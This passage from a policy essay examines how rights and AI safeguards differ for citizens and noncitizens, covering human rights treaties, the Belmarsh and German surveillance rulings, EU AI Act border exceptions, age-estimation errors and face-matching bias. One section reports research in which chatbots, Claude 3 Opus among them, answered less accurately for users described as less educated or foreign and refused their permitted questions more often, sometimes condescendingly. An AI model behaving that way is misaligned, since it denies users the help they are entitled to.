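The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, explained how the Covenant applies to foreigners in its General Comment 15 of 1986. The rights apply "irrespective of reciprocity, and irrespective of his or her nationality or statelessness", so a state can't deny them to foreigners because of how another country treats the state's own citizens. The Committee recognised exceptions written into the Covenant. Article 25 reserves voting for citizens,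 and Article 13, on expulsion, protects only aliens. States may generally decide whom to admit, but once people are in the territory they have the Covenant's rights, including privacy.

The United States accepts much less than this. When it ratified the treaty, it declared that the main articles don't by themselves create rights that people can enforce in US courts. It also said it understood the treaty to permit distinctions that are, at minimum, rationally related to a legitimate government aim. The different rules for citizens and noncitizens at the border camera would probably pass that test, even with 75-year storage for noncitizens.

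The sharper dispute concerns people abroad. Since 1995 the US government has read "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction" in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as requiring both conditions. On this reading, the Covenant doesn't cover a German in Berlin whom the National Security Agency monitors. The drafting history gives the US position some support. In 1950 Eleanor Roosevelt, negotiating for the United States, pressed for the reference to territory because the government did not want a duty to ensure rights for people in countries it was occupying.

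Harold Koh, then the State Department's chief lawyer, argued in a 2010 memorandum that the government should abandon its position that the treaty applies only within US territory. He read the territorial limit as applying only to the duty to "ensure" rights, so a state must still "respect" the rights of people under its effective control wherever they are. That reading fits well with Roosevelt's worry that the United States would have to guarantee rights in occupied countries, for example by passing laws there. The government nevertheless kept its position. In 2014 the Committee told it that surveillance must respect people's privacy whatever their nationality or location. The Committee's interpretations carry authority, but it can't compel a state to accept them.

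The committee that supervises the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination said in 2004 that differences in treatment based on citizenship or immigration status are discriminatory unless they serve a legitimate aim and are proportionate to it. The convention prohibits distinctions based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin, but Article 1(2) excludes "distinctions, exclusions, restrictions or preferences" that a state makes between citizens and noncitizens. That exception seems to favour defenders of citizenship tiers, but the committee reads it narrowly.

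Qatar complained to the International Court of Justice that the United Arab Emirates had expelled and excluded Qatari nationals. In 2021 the court held, by 11 votes to 6, that "national origin" in the convention against racial discrimination doesn't include current nationality. The convention therefore offers little protection against a camera rule that covers every foreigner, though it would still prohibit a rule that used citizenship as a pretext for sorting people by ethnicity. Article 1(2), which exempts distinctions between citizens and non-citizens, limits only that convention. It doesn't permit states to breach the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no matching exception.

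### The Belmarsh judgment

In *A & Ors v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered legal protections that differed by citizenship. Nine foreign nationals, none of them charged with a crime, challenged a power to detain them indefinitely on suspicion of terrorism. Lawyers call it the Belmarsh case, after the London prison that held some of the men.

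The power arose from a gap in immigration law. Britain could lock up a foreigner while arranging a deportation, but only for as long as the arrangements reasonably took. Since 1996, European human rights law had barred it from deporting anyone to a country where they faced a real risk of torture, however dangerous they were. It therefore had to release some foreign suspects whom it could neither deport nor prosecute. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government suspended part of the right to liberty, and Parliament let the Home Secretary certify foreign suspects for detention. Detainees could still leave for any country that would accept them, and two did, one for Morocco and one for France.

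Governments may suspend that right only in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and only as far as the emergency strictly requires. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, did not overturn the government's judgment that there was such an emergency, but the evidence showed that the measure did not match the threat. By intelligence estimates, more than a thousand people from Britain had attended training camps in Afghanistan. According to evidence given to an official review, British nationals made up nearly half of the people of interest to the authorities over international terrorism. The detention power left British suspects free and let foreign suspects continue their activities from across the English Channel.

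The discrimination argument depended on whom the detainees were compared with. The government compared them with foreign suspects it could deport, which made the inability to deport look like a good reason for detention. The detainees compared themselves with British suspects, whom the state also couldn't deport. Bingham preferred the second comparison, because the purpose of the power was security and the threat "did not depend on their nationality or immigration status". He accepted that the government's comparison might work for an immigration measure. Immigration law has to treat citizens differently because only they have a right to live in the country.

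The Court of Appeal had thought it odd to fault ministers for detaining fewer people rather than more. Bingham answered that every discriminatory measure affects fewer people than a general one would, and that ministers had to justify the difference in treatment, not the measure itself. Ministers had argued that detaining British citizens in this way would be "a very grave step". A parliamentary committee found that argument extraordinary, since a foreigner has the same interest in not being locked up.

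The detainees won by eight votes to one, although one of the eight, Lord Hoffmann, ruled for them because he found no emergency of the required kind. The court set aside the order suspending the right to liberty and declared the detention power incompatible with human rights law, as the LCCSA's *A (FC) & ORS v SECRETARY OF STATE FOR THE HOME DEPARTMENT* (2004) records. Under British law such a declaration doesn't cancel an Act of Parliament, so it was up to ministers to provide a remedy. The Institute of Race Relations' *Law lords rule terror detentions discriminatory and disproportionate* reported at once that some human rights groups feared the government would extend imprisonment without trial. In 2005 Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which could impose curfews and electronic tags on foreigners and British citizens alike. The change got foreign suspects out of prison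 but subjected citizens to new restrictions without trial.

Bingham's method can be applied to AI systems by identifying the purpose of a tier and then checking whether the people on each side differ in a way that matters for that purpose. At the border camera, visitors and citizens differ when the purpose is to confirm a departure, but not when it is to keep an archive for the police. Control of a photograph is a much less weighty interest than liberty, so a court might accept weaker reasons for treating the two groups differently. Control over personal data is still not a trivial interest. In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not indefinitely keep the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted.

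### The German judgment

The men in Belmarsh were in Britain. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) concerned a German agency that was listening to people who had never been to Germany.

The Federal Intelligence Service, Germany's foreign spy agency, collects communications in bulk from cables and satellites and searches them for selected terms. A 2016 law gave this practice a legal basis for the first time. It required the agency to filter out and delete the communications of German citizens and people in Germany before analysing the rest. It set no threshold of suspicion for monitoring foreigners abroad, because the legislature had assumed that Germany's basic rights did not apply to them. Most of the people who complained were journalists reporting on human rights violations in conflict zones and authoritarian states.

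The court noted that the constitution binds the German state to the basic rights without mentioning a territorial limit. Some of those rights, such as freedom of assembly, belong only to "all Germans", but the privacy of telecommunications has no such restriction. The judges therefore saw no textual reason to stop protecting it at the border. They also saw a practical reason to protect it abroad, because data now crosses borders by whatever route is technically convenient, and the agency's reach has grown with it. The agency's budget roughly doubled, from €475.5 million in 2011 to €966.5 million in 2019. If rights ended at the border, they would not keep up with the power they are meant to limit.

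The court's ruling restricts only German officials and gives them no new power over anyone. The government's side could object that extending German rights abroad interferes with other countries, but the court replied that its ruling imposes nothing on Kenya or Brazil.

The judges then found that the law failed. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the ruling, *In their current form, the Federal Intelligence Service's powers to conduct surveillance* (2020), the law did not confine the surveillance to precise purposes, adequately protect journalists and lawyers, limit what the agency could pass to others, or provide full independent oversight. The court gave the legislature until the end of 2021 to fix it. A new law came into force in January 2022 and created an independent oversight council.

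Foreigners did not gain the same protection as Germans, whose communications the agency must still filter out. The court held that bulk surveillance without specific suspicion can be lawful abroad if the law limits it, since the government needs foreign intelligence and can't easily gather it in other ways. It also reasoned that surveillance is less likely to lead to action against people abroad, because Germany has less power over them. But the agency may not conduct "global and sweeping surveillance", may keep traffic data (who contacted whom, and when) for no more than six months, and must stop analysing a conversation that reveals the most intimate parts of private life.

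A speaker for the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers and privacy campaigners, welcomed the principle but complained that the judgment's many exceptions already undercut it. The complaint is fair if universal protection means identical rules. If it means only a basic minimum, the judgment shows what that minimum looks like when a government still runs a foreign intelligence service. The court did not decide whether the law could treat Germans better than other EU citizens, partly because the answer depended on unsettled EU law.

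The European Court of Human Rights has since taken a similar view. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v United Kingdom* (2023), two people living outside Britain complained about British bulk interception. The British government argued that the European Convention on Human Rights did not cover them. The court disagreed, holding that the interference with their privacy happened in Britain, where the agency intercepted and searched the messages.

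### The EU AI Act at the border

The EU's AI Act of 2024 tests how far European legislators accept the universal view when they write rules for new technology. Its protections don't generally depend on nationality. It classes most AI used in migration, asylum and border control as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. European Commission examples of high-risk systems include one that flags a named traveller as a migration risk because a journey took abnormally long, even if a human makes the final assessment. Lawmakers also acknowledged in the Act's preamble that people in migration procedures are often in a "particularly vulnerable position". Yet several provisions give them less than the general rule:

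| Provision | General rule | Migration and border control |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(h), live face recognition | Police may not use it in publicly accessible spaces, with listed exceptions | The preamble excludes border control areas from "publicly accessible spaces" |
| Article 5(1)(f), emotion recognition | No one may use it at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons | Authorities may use it, under the high-risk rules |
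| Article 5(1)(d), predicting crime | No one may predict a person's offending from profiling alone | The ban doesn't mention predictions of irregular migration |
| Article 14(5), remote biometric identification | Two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it | EU or national law may waive the second person |
| Article 49(4), register of high-risk systems | The public can read the entries | Entries go into a section that only the Commission and certain authorities can read |
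| Article 111(1), existing systems | Older public-sector systems must comply by August 2, 2030 | AI in the EU's large databases has until December 31, 2030 |

The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them until December 2, 2027 for migration systems and other sensitive uses such as hiring. Legislators made this change because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

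#ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition of migrant rights and digital rights groups, condemned the Act in a joint statement in March 2024. It objected that the Act fails to ban risk profiling and lie detectors in migration and surrounds their use with secrecy. In its view the EU has created a separate, weaker legal framework for police, migration and security authorities. Governments answered during the negotiations that these authorities do vital work with sensitive operational data and need room to use AI.

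The coalition's case is strongest on emotion recognition. In the preamble, the legislators justify the ban at work and school by the weak scientific basis for reading emotions and the imbalance of power in those settings. Software that can't read a pupil's face reliably won't do better with an exhausted asylum seeker speaking through an interpreter, and an asylum officer has more power over an applicant than a teacher has over a pupil. The European Parliament's proposed ban of June 2023 covered border management, but the final text, negotiated with member states' governments, did not. Under Bingham's method, the governments would need to point to a relevant difference between the classroom and the asylum interview, and operational need isn't one if the tool doesn't work.

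The face recognition rule is easier to defend at passport control, because a border check exists to establish who someone is, while people in a city square can usually expect to be anonymous. That reason doesn't apply away from the border. The ban covers law enforcement, which the Act defines by reference to crime. On a plain reading, in a country where overstaying isn't a crime, the ban would not stop an immigration authority from scanning a railway station for people who have overstayed. The GDPR would still limit such a scan.

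The second-person check applies when a system searches for an unknown face in a database, but not when a passport gate compares travellers with their own documents. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, legislators can drop the check where they consider it disproportionate. The preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, refers to the "specificities" of border control and policing without saying what they are. The same passage explains that the two people may include the system's operator, and that automatic logs may be enough to record their checks. An officer alone at a remote crossing at night may well have no colleague to ask, but such a light burden rarely justifies a general exemption, and a false match can lead to detention or a missed asylum claim.

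The secrecy of the register has a better rationale, since smugglers could learn from a detailed entry how to avoid a system. That would justify withholding technical settings, but not hiding the fact that a ministry uses a program to assess asylum claims, which an applicant's lawyer needs to know to challenge a decision. The Act generally requires authorities to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them. This helps each applicant, but researchers and journalists still can't see the overall pattern.

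Police work on EU citizens falls under the same two exceptions. A German whose face matches a police watchlist can lose the second check just as a migrant can, and the police system also goes into the closed part of the register. So in these provisions the EU set lower standards for an activity, and noncitizens suffer more because they are subject to it more often. The gaps in the bans apply more directly to migration.

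The late date for large databases matters less than it appears. It applies to the systems listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex X*, starting with the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts for police and border guards. The list also includes the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS, the travel authorisation scheme for visitors who don't need a visa. ETIAS rules allow software to compare applicants with risk indicators that include age range, sex, nationality, education and job group, although officials must review the cases it flags.

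Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, these databases have until the end of 2030 to comply if their AI enters service before August 2, 2027. Other existing public-sector systems, such as those in a welfare office, have only five months less. The databases' greater advantage is that Article 111(1) doesn't move their deadline forward if their design changes significantly, whereas a welfare office must comply earlier if it makes such a change after the high-risk rules start. The Article 5 bans apply to both throughout. The 2026 postponement shortened the gap between the start of the high-risk rules and the databases' deadline from more than four years to about three, but it did so by delaying the rules for everyone else.

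### What a state can owe to strangers

Critics of the universal view say that no state can deliver the protections it calls for. Germany can't provide German judges and police for eight billion people. If a right to privacy means that some government must secure it, only the governments that rule the places where people live can do so. The argument for dividing protective duties among states starts from this fact.

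The usual reply separates not harming people from providing for them. Germany can't protect the journalist in Nairobi from the Kenyan police, but it can refrain from tapping her phone without adequate grounds. It can show everyone the same restraint at once, because restraint doesn't use up officers and courtrooms as protection does. Koh makes this distinction in his reading of "respect" and "ensure". The Federal Constitutional Court also made it when it treated the privacy of telecommunications as a right against interference by the German state, but accepted that the state's duties to protect people might be more limited abroad.

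The American philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that rights can't be neatly divided into those that require restraint and those that require help. He held that every basic right brings a duty to avoid depriving people of it, a duty to protect them from others who would, and a duty to help those who have already lost it. Privacy, for example, requires laws against stalkers and data thieves as well as restraint by spies. Supporters of universal protections can accept this and still hold that a state owes all three duties to people under its rule, and at least the first to everyone its systems affect.

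Human reviewers, interpreters and appeal panels cost money, however, and limits on surveillance cause agencies to miss leads. The state takes on the expense by choosing to act, much as a builder who digs up a pavement has to pay for the fence around the hole. An agency that can't afford to check its matches can search for fewer faces. The lost leads are a more serious problem, because the people killed in a missed plot never chose the programme. That is a reason to permit intelligence gathering under limits, as the German court does, and to reject a version of the universal view that would forbid it.

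Some protections can't be extended to people abroad. An agency can't notify a suspected arms dealer in a hostile state that it is reading his messages and invite him to appeal. Germany's constitutional court instead required independent overseers to examine the surveillance on behalf of people who will never know about it. The court also required limits on passing intelligence to foreign services. Even a duty only to avoid harming people abroad would call for such limits, because if German spies hand a journalist's messages to the regime she writes about and its police arrest her, Germany has done more than fail to protect her.

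Companies are less able than states to secure people's rights, but they can still avoid violating them. Under the *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), states must protect people within their territory or jurisdiction, and companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, whether or not the local government does. By that standard, an AI company that refuses to sell a model for mass surveillance of Americans should also refuse to sell it for mass surveillance of Kenyans. It could still sell the model for investigating particular threats in either country.

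## Whether systems can tell who belongs in which group

A promise to protect minors, citizens or people in France helps only those the system recognises as such. Every defence of tiered safeguards therefore depends on the system sorting people correctly, and the designers who choose the sorting method are rarely harmed by its mistakes.

### A worked example

A hypothetical chatbot has a million users, 10% of whom are minors. Its age predictor misses 12% of the minors and flags 5% of the adults as minors, so 12,000 minors get the adult settings and 45,000 adults get the teen settings. About a third of the 133,000 flagged accounts belong to adults, even though the predictor is right about 95% of adults.

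This happens because adults far outnumber minors. If only 2% of users were minors, the same predictor would flag 17,600 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to adults.

A predictor of this kind usually produces a score, and the company sets the score above which it treats someone as a minor. Raising that threshold misclassifies fewer adults but more minors, and lowering it does the reverse. The table uses the same million users and 10%, and all its error rates are also illustrative.

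| Threshold | Minors given adult settings | Adults given teen settings | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: misses 25% of minors, flags 2% of adults | 25,000 | 18,000 | 19% |
| Middle: misses 12%, flags 5% | 12,000 | 45,000 | 34% |
| Strict: misses 5%, flags 15% | 5,000 | 135,000 | 59% |

There is no technically correct row. A company that worries most about a suicidal 14-year-old will choose the strict threshold, and one that worries about losing subscribers will choose the lenient one. Reducing both errors at once requires a better predictor.

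### Age prediction in chatbots

OpenAI predicts users' ages from how they use their accounts. According to its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may consider the general topics someone talks about, the times of day they log in and how long the account has existed. OpenAI can act on the prediction even if the user gave an adult's date of birth at sign-up. Predictions also change, so an adult can lose the adult version after using it for some time. Usage patterns are weak evidence for people close to 18, since a 19-year-old student who asks about coursework every afternoon probably uses ChatGPT much as a 17-year-old does.

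ChatGPT's age predictor classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Sherwood News. The figure emerged during a dispute over OpenAI's planned "adult mode". The company's council of mental health experts unanimously opposed the feature, and OpenAI postponed it. Sherwood News gives no sample size or margin of error for the figure, and no rate for adults misclassified as minors. Without the rate for adults, nobody outside the company can tell which row of the table ChatGPT resembles.

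TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults wrongly placed in the teen version who see the demand to prove their age as an invasion of privacy. Such complaints can't show how often the system misclassifies people, and they come almost entirely from adults, because a 15-year-old with adult settings has little reason to report the mistake. A company that judged its predictor by complaints would drift towards a threshold that treats more users as adults.

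Sorting users correctly also achieves little if the safeguards for their group fail. The Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews media for families, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch of ChatGPT's teen version. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the safeguard against explicit sexual role-play worked. But when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, no alert reached the parent.

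### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation has much better public evidence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, lets companies submit software and tests it on about 11 million photographs of people whose ages are known. The photographs come from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices.

One measure of age-estimation software is its mean absolute error, the average gap in years between the estimated and true age. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a report that NIST updated until August 2025, gives results for people aged 18 to 24. Software from the German company Cognitec had a mean error of 2.5 years on 111,937 immigration office photographs. The median error was 2.0 years, so about half the estimates were off by more than that. On 236,052 border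 photographs, which officers take with a webcam, the mean error was 3.1 years.

With errors that large, a cut-off at exactly 18 would let through many 17-year-olds. Shops and websites therefore often use a higher "challenge age", commonly 25, and ask anyone who looks younger for other proof of age. Cognitec's software judged 2.7% of the 17-year-olds in the office photographs to be 25 or older. Raising the challenge age to 28 cut that to 0.6%, but meant asking more adults for documents.

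Those percentages are averages over both sexes and six regions of birth, which NIST uses as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. The results differ a good deal between these groups. The next table gives the share of 17-year-olds whom four companies' software judged to be at least 25, again using office photographs, with NIST's margins in percentage points.

| Software | East African girls | East African boys | East European girls | East European boys |
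|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 8% ± 3 | 0.6% ± 0.6 | 0.6% ± 0.6 | 0% |
| Idemia | 3% ± 2 | 0% | 3% ± 2 | 0% |
| Regula | 7% ± 2 | 0.3% ± 0.3 | 2% ± 1 | 0% |
| Yoti | 11% ± 3 | 1.2% ± 0.9 | 5% ± 2 | 0.6% ± 0.6 |

A zero means the sample contained no errors, so the true rate may be slightly higher. Even allowing for the margins of error, Cognitec's software made errors on East African girls far more often than on the other three groups. *FATE*, a set of NIST slides (Hanaoka 2025), shows a similar pattern in the average error for people aged 14 to 30, which ranges from 1.8 years for East European men to 3.3 years for East African women.

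Age estimation software is improving. In May 2026 the German company Dermalog had the lowest error rate at a challenge age of 25, at 1.7%, plus or minus one point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. A new version of Cognitec's software entered the top five on that measure and reduced its average error for East African women.

NIST's photographs show people who weren't trying to trick an age check, so its tests leave out disguises, make-up and pictures held up to the camera, all of which matter online. In July 2025, soon after Britain began enforcing age checks for adult content, users found that they could pass a face check on Discord, a chat service, using a character from a video game.

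### Asylum seekers who say they are children

The UK plans to use facial age estimation on people who say they are under 18 and arrive without documents, often in small boats. The Home Office's public guide, *Facial age estimation* (2026), describes testing throughout 2026 and use at the border in 2027. Cognitec won the contract.

Immigration officers already judge age by eye when it is in doubt. They may treat someone as an adult straight away only if two officers independently judge that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" an age significantly over 18. Anyone else whose age is in doubt is treated as a child and referred to a local authority, often for a longer assessment by social workers. Errors can house a child with adult strangers or put an adult in a children's home or a school.

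Between July and December 2025, the officers assessed 1,885 people as adults, and 17% of them later turned out to be children, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments* puts the number of children at 326. Only a little over half of the 1,885 were sent for a full assessment, so there may be more errors. These errors are the best argument for trying software, since the alternative is to rely on the judgment of two tired officers at the quayside.

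In April 2025 the Home Office tested seven facial age estimation algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the internal report. Even the best supplier's software tended to overestimate minors' ages, and its average estimate for 17-year-olds was above 18. For boys and men from sub-Saharan Africa, the average error was double that of other groups. For girls from the region it was 4.6 years, enough to put a 14-year-old's estimated age above 18. People from sub-Saharan Africa were also the largest group whose age officials questioned in 2025.

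The Home Office report doesn't make clear whether that supplier is Cognitec, so Lighthouse Reports also analysed NIST's results for the version Cognitec submitted in April 2026. With the cut-off at 18, the software classed more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults in office photographs and more than two-thirds in border photographs. It classed more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, compared with fewer than a quarter of East European 16-year-olds.

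Conditions in Britain look more like those in the border photographs. The Home Office had pictures of about 500 people from their first encounter with officials, and found these "routinely worse" than pictures of the same people taken months later. It could not tell whether the poor age estimates came from the photography or from exhaustion and trauma, which may make a face look older.

A higher challenge age would prevent most of these mistakes, but Lighthouse Reports points out that it would also widen the relative gap between groups. A West African 16-year-old is more than twice as likely as an East European one to pass for an adult at a cut-off of 18, and more than ten times as likely at 24. The wider gap is a poor reason to keep the cut-off low, because raising it would reduce the number of children mistaken for adults in both groups. But a higher cut-off would not correct the bias in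 the age estimates, and the remaining errors would fall mostly on African children.

The guide says the software can allow a margin like the one officers apply, but gives no number. After a Court of Appeal ruling in 2019, the Home Office did set a number, telling officers they could skip the full assessment only if a person looked at least 25. It went back to "significantly over 18" after the Supreme Court upheld that wording in 2021.

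The Home Office says that the estimate is only one more piece of information and that officers will make every decision. This protects children less than it seems to, because officers would not use the software when they are satisfied that someone is a child. The children it assesses would therefore mostly be those who look old for their age. Because the software also judges by the face, it will probably mistake them for adults too. If two officers wrongly judged a 16-year-old to be an adult, the estimate could seem to confirm their judgement without being independent evidence for it.

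The stated purpose also affects where the threshold is likely to be set. The guide presents the software mainly as a way to safeguard children, while the announcement quoted in Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* promises to "crack down on fake claims by small boat arrivals posing as children". Someone who cares most about protecting children would set a high threshold and accept that some adults will be treated as children, whereas a minister who cares most about false claims would set a low one. The Home Office has asked the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to review the trials. The review will be more useful if it reports errors separately for African girls in photographs taken at the quayside.

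### Matching a face to a file

The US border camera system takes a traveller's citizenship from the file it matches to their face. It can fail to match a traveller to their own file, or it can match them to someone else's and give them the safeguards for that person's legal status.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, measures how face recognition errors vary by country of birth. They ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Rates of wrong matches often differed between groups by a factor of ten and sometimes by more than a hundred. They were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for East Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter. Rates of failure to recognise the right person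 varied much less, usually by a factor below three.

The best algorithms in 2019 showed almost no difference between groups when searching a database. One of them came from NEC, the Japanese company whose software the border agency uses. The agency told Congress in 2020 that its own records also showed virtually no difference. But the error rates in its 2025 rule are averages, and wrong matches are most likely between people of the same sex and region of birth. On a flight from Lagos or Seoul, the gallery of photos that travelers are compared against is full of such people, so the agency should publish results by route.

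### Doubtful cases and appeals

The default for people a system can't place decides who bears the cost of uncertainty.

| System | Default in doubtful cases | Who pays if the default is wrong | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Teen version | Adults, who lose some content and features | Live selfie or government identity document |
| Shop or website with a challenge age of 25 | Treat the customer as possibly under 18 | Young adults | Show an identity document on the spot |
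| UK border, disputed age | Treat as a child, unless two officers are sure | Children who may have to live with an adult | Longer assessment by a local authority |
| US border, unproven citizenship | Inspect as an alien | Citizens who can't prove it | Produce evidence of citizenship |

The usual advice is to default to the tier with more protection. This works for ChatGPT because few adults would lie to get into the teen version, and an adult placed there by mistake can get out. At a border, a default to citizenship would reward anyone who claimed to be a citizen, so the American rule is to presume that people are not citizens. If an officer orders the removal of someone who still swears to be a citizen, a judge reviews the claim under immigration regulations.

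That reasoning concerns who may enter the country, and it needn't also govern how long the government keeps the photograph. U.S. Customs and Border Protection could inspect someone whose citizenship is in doubt as an alien, but store the photograph separately until the claim is settled and delete it if the person turns out to be American. Using the same answer about citizenship for every safeguard is convenient for the agency, but it harms Americans who have lost their passports more than necessary.

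People who appeal usually have to supply the evidence whose absence caused the doubt. When adults dispute ChatGPT's prediction of their age, an outside company, Persona, checks their selfies and identity documents. Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Users can refuse and stay in the teen version. These terms are reasonable, but verification isn't available to every account. If face software is typically wrong by two years or more, a selfie also can't settle much for an 18-year-old. The young adults most likely to be put in the wrong group are therefore also the ones most likely to need a document.

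An adult in that position loses some features of a chatbot, but an asylum seeker without papers can lose much more and has no document to send. British law offers a real remedy, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that judges must decide for themselves whether a person whose age is disputed is a child. But someone whom officers have already placed among adults must first find a lawyer or social worker who believes them. The guide describes no way for a person to see the software's estimate or challenge it. In an open letter, *UK Home Office Should Halt AI Experiment on Children Seeking Asylum* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks the department how people could scrutinise and contest the result. Jha (2026), in *Classified Before Heard*, objects that the estimate acts as a gatekeeper to child protection before anyone has heard the child's full account. Giving the person the photograph, the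 estimate and its margin of error would take little effort, and a lawyer could then point out that the picture was dark or that the software does badly on Eritrean girls.

### Sorting that nobody intended

A chatbot can also treat people differently when no rule tells it to. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and the small, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. They put a short invented biography before each question, varying the user's education, fluency in English and country of origin. The questions were multiple-choice and covered common misconceptions and school science, so each answer was either right or wrong.

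The models were less accurate for users described as less educated or less fluent, and least accurate for users described as both. Claude 3 Opus also did worse on both sets of questions when the user was described as Iranian. It refused nearly 11% of questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% of questions without a user biography. The researchers read its refusals and judged 43.7% of those to less educated users condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users.

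The biographies were invented, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way. The researchers did not measure the effect on real users. But many chatbots now remember earlier conversations, so if a user once mentions leaving school at 14, the chatbot may take that into account in every later answer.

Those three models are several generations old, and their error rates don't describe the systems people use in December 2026. Later tests have used subtler cues and reached mixed results. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI changed only the user's name in ChatGPT requests. They found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in around 1% for some tasks with older models. But the study looked for stereotypes, and a model can give someone a worse answer without using one.

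In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Matthew Kearney, Reuben Binns and Yarin Gal tested the newer Qwen3, from China's Alibaba, and a larger Llama 3. They used real conversations by people of known backgrounds, so the models' only clue to a user's background was how the user wrote. Their answers to the same factual questions still varied with the writer's background, including questions about medical symptoms and what salary to ask for.

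A person disadvantaged by this kind of sorting has no default setting to rely on and no decision to appeal, because no settings page shows the sorting. Outsiders can detect it only by sending the same question with different descriptions of the user and comparing the answers. Companies could run that comparison before each release and publish accuracy and refusal rates for each kind of user, much as NIST reports the accuracy of face recognition by demographic group.

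## Whether less-protected groups become the test population

Developers find many of the faults in a new face matcher or lie detector only by trying it on people, who bear the early mistakes while later users get the improved version. If one group can't easily refuse a trial, complain or sue, developers have a reason to start with that group. Critics believe this happens routinely at borders and in poor countries. The incentive makes that plausible, but the record of trials is mixed. Some fit the critics' account closely, while in others developers tested on their own citizens or on people who gained from taking part.

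### What a trial costs under strict and weak rules

A developer's expected cost for a trial has two parts:

cost = compliance + (people harmed × chance of liability × payout)

Suppose a company tries a product on 10,000 people and harms 10 of them wherever the trial takes place. Under strict rules, it spends $200,000 on consent, review and monitoring, and each injured person has a 50% chance of winning $100,000. Under weak rules, it spends $20,000, and each injured person has a 5% chance of winning $20,000. These figures and the variations in the lower rows are invented.

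| Where and how the company runs the trial | Compliance | Expected payouts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, under strict rules | $200,000 | 10 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $500,000 | $700,000 |
| Abroad, under weak rules | $20,000 | 10 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Abroad, but injured people can sue in the company's home courts | $20,000 | $500,000 | $520,000 |
| Abroad, but a review board insists on home standards | $200,000 | $10,000 | $210,000 |
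| Abroad, then a full repeat at home | $220,000 | $510,000 | $730,000 |
| Abroad, then a repeat at home with half the faults fixed | $220,000 | $260,000 | $480,000 |

The first two trials injure the same number of people, but the company saves $670,000 by going abroad. Most of that saving, $490,000, is money injured people could have expected to receive under strict rules. Assuming equal injuries also makes the weak rules look better than they are, since monitoring usually prevents some injuries.

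The other rows show what weakens the incentive to test abroad. A review board that enforces home standards helps, but the trial abroad is still far cheaper because injured people there rarely win damages. Holding the company liable at home for injuries abroad removes much more of the saving. So does a home regulator that won't accept foreign results, perhaps because the people, diseases or roads are too different. If the company must repeat the whole trial at home, going abroad is pointless unless it uses the foreign trial to find and fix the worst faults first. The company will also stay at home if it expects a scandal to cost it more than $670,000, so a famous company has more reason to be careful than an obscure contractor.

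A government agency that tests a system at its own border seldom pays damages to foreigners. It benefits mainly from not having to offer them a choice or answer complaints from voters.

### Uber's move to Arizona

Uber's self-driving car trial is a clear example of AI testing moving to weaker rules within the United States. In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a state testing permit. The permit cost $150 and would have required Uber to report crashes and any time a human driver had to take over. Uber argued that it didn't need one because a person sat behind the wheel. California revoked the cars' registrations within about a week, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, where the governor had promised light regulation and publicly welcomed them.

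In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. She wasn't an Uber customer and had not agreed to take part in a test.

The company and its cars stayed the same while the rules changed, so the move is hard to explain by anything other than the rules. The saving was also limited, since Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, lost permission to test in Arizona and later sold its self-driving business. The weaker rules exposed residents of a rich country, most of them citizens.

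### The charge of beta testing

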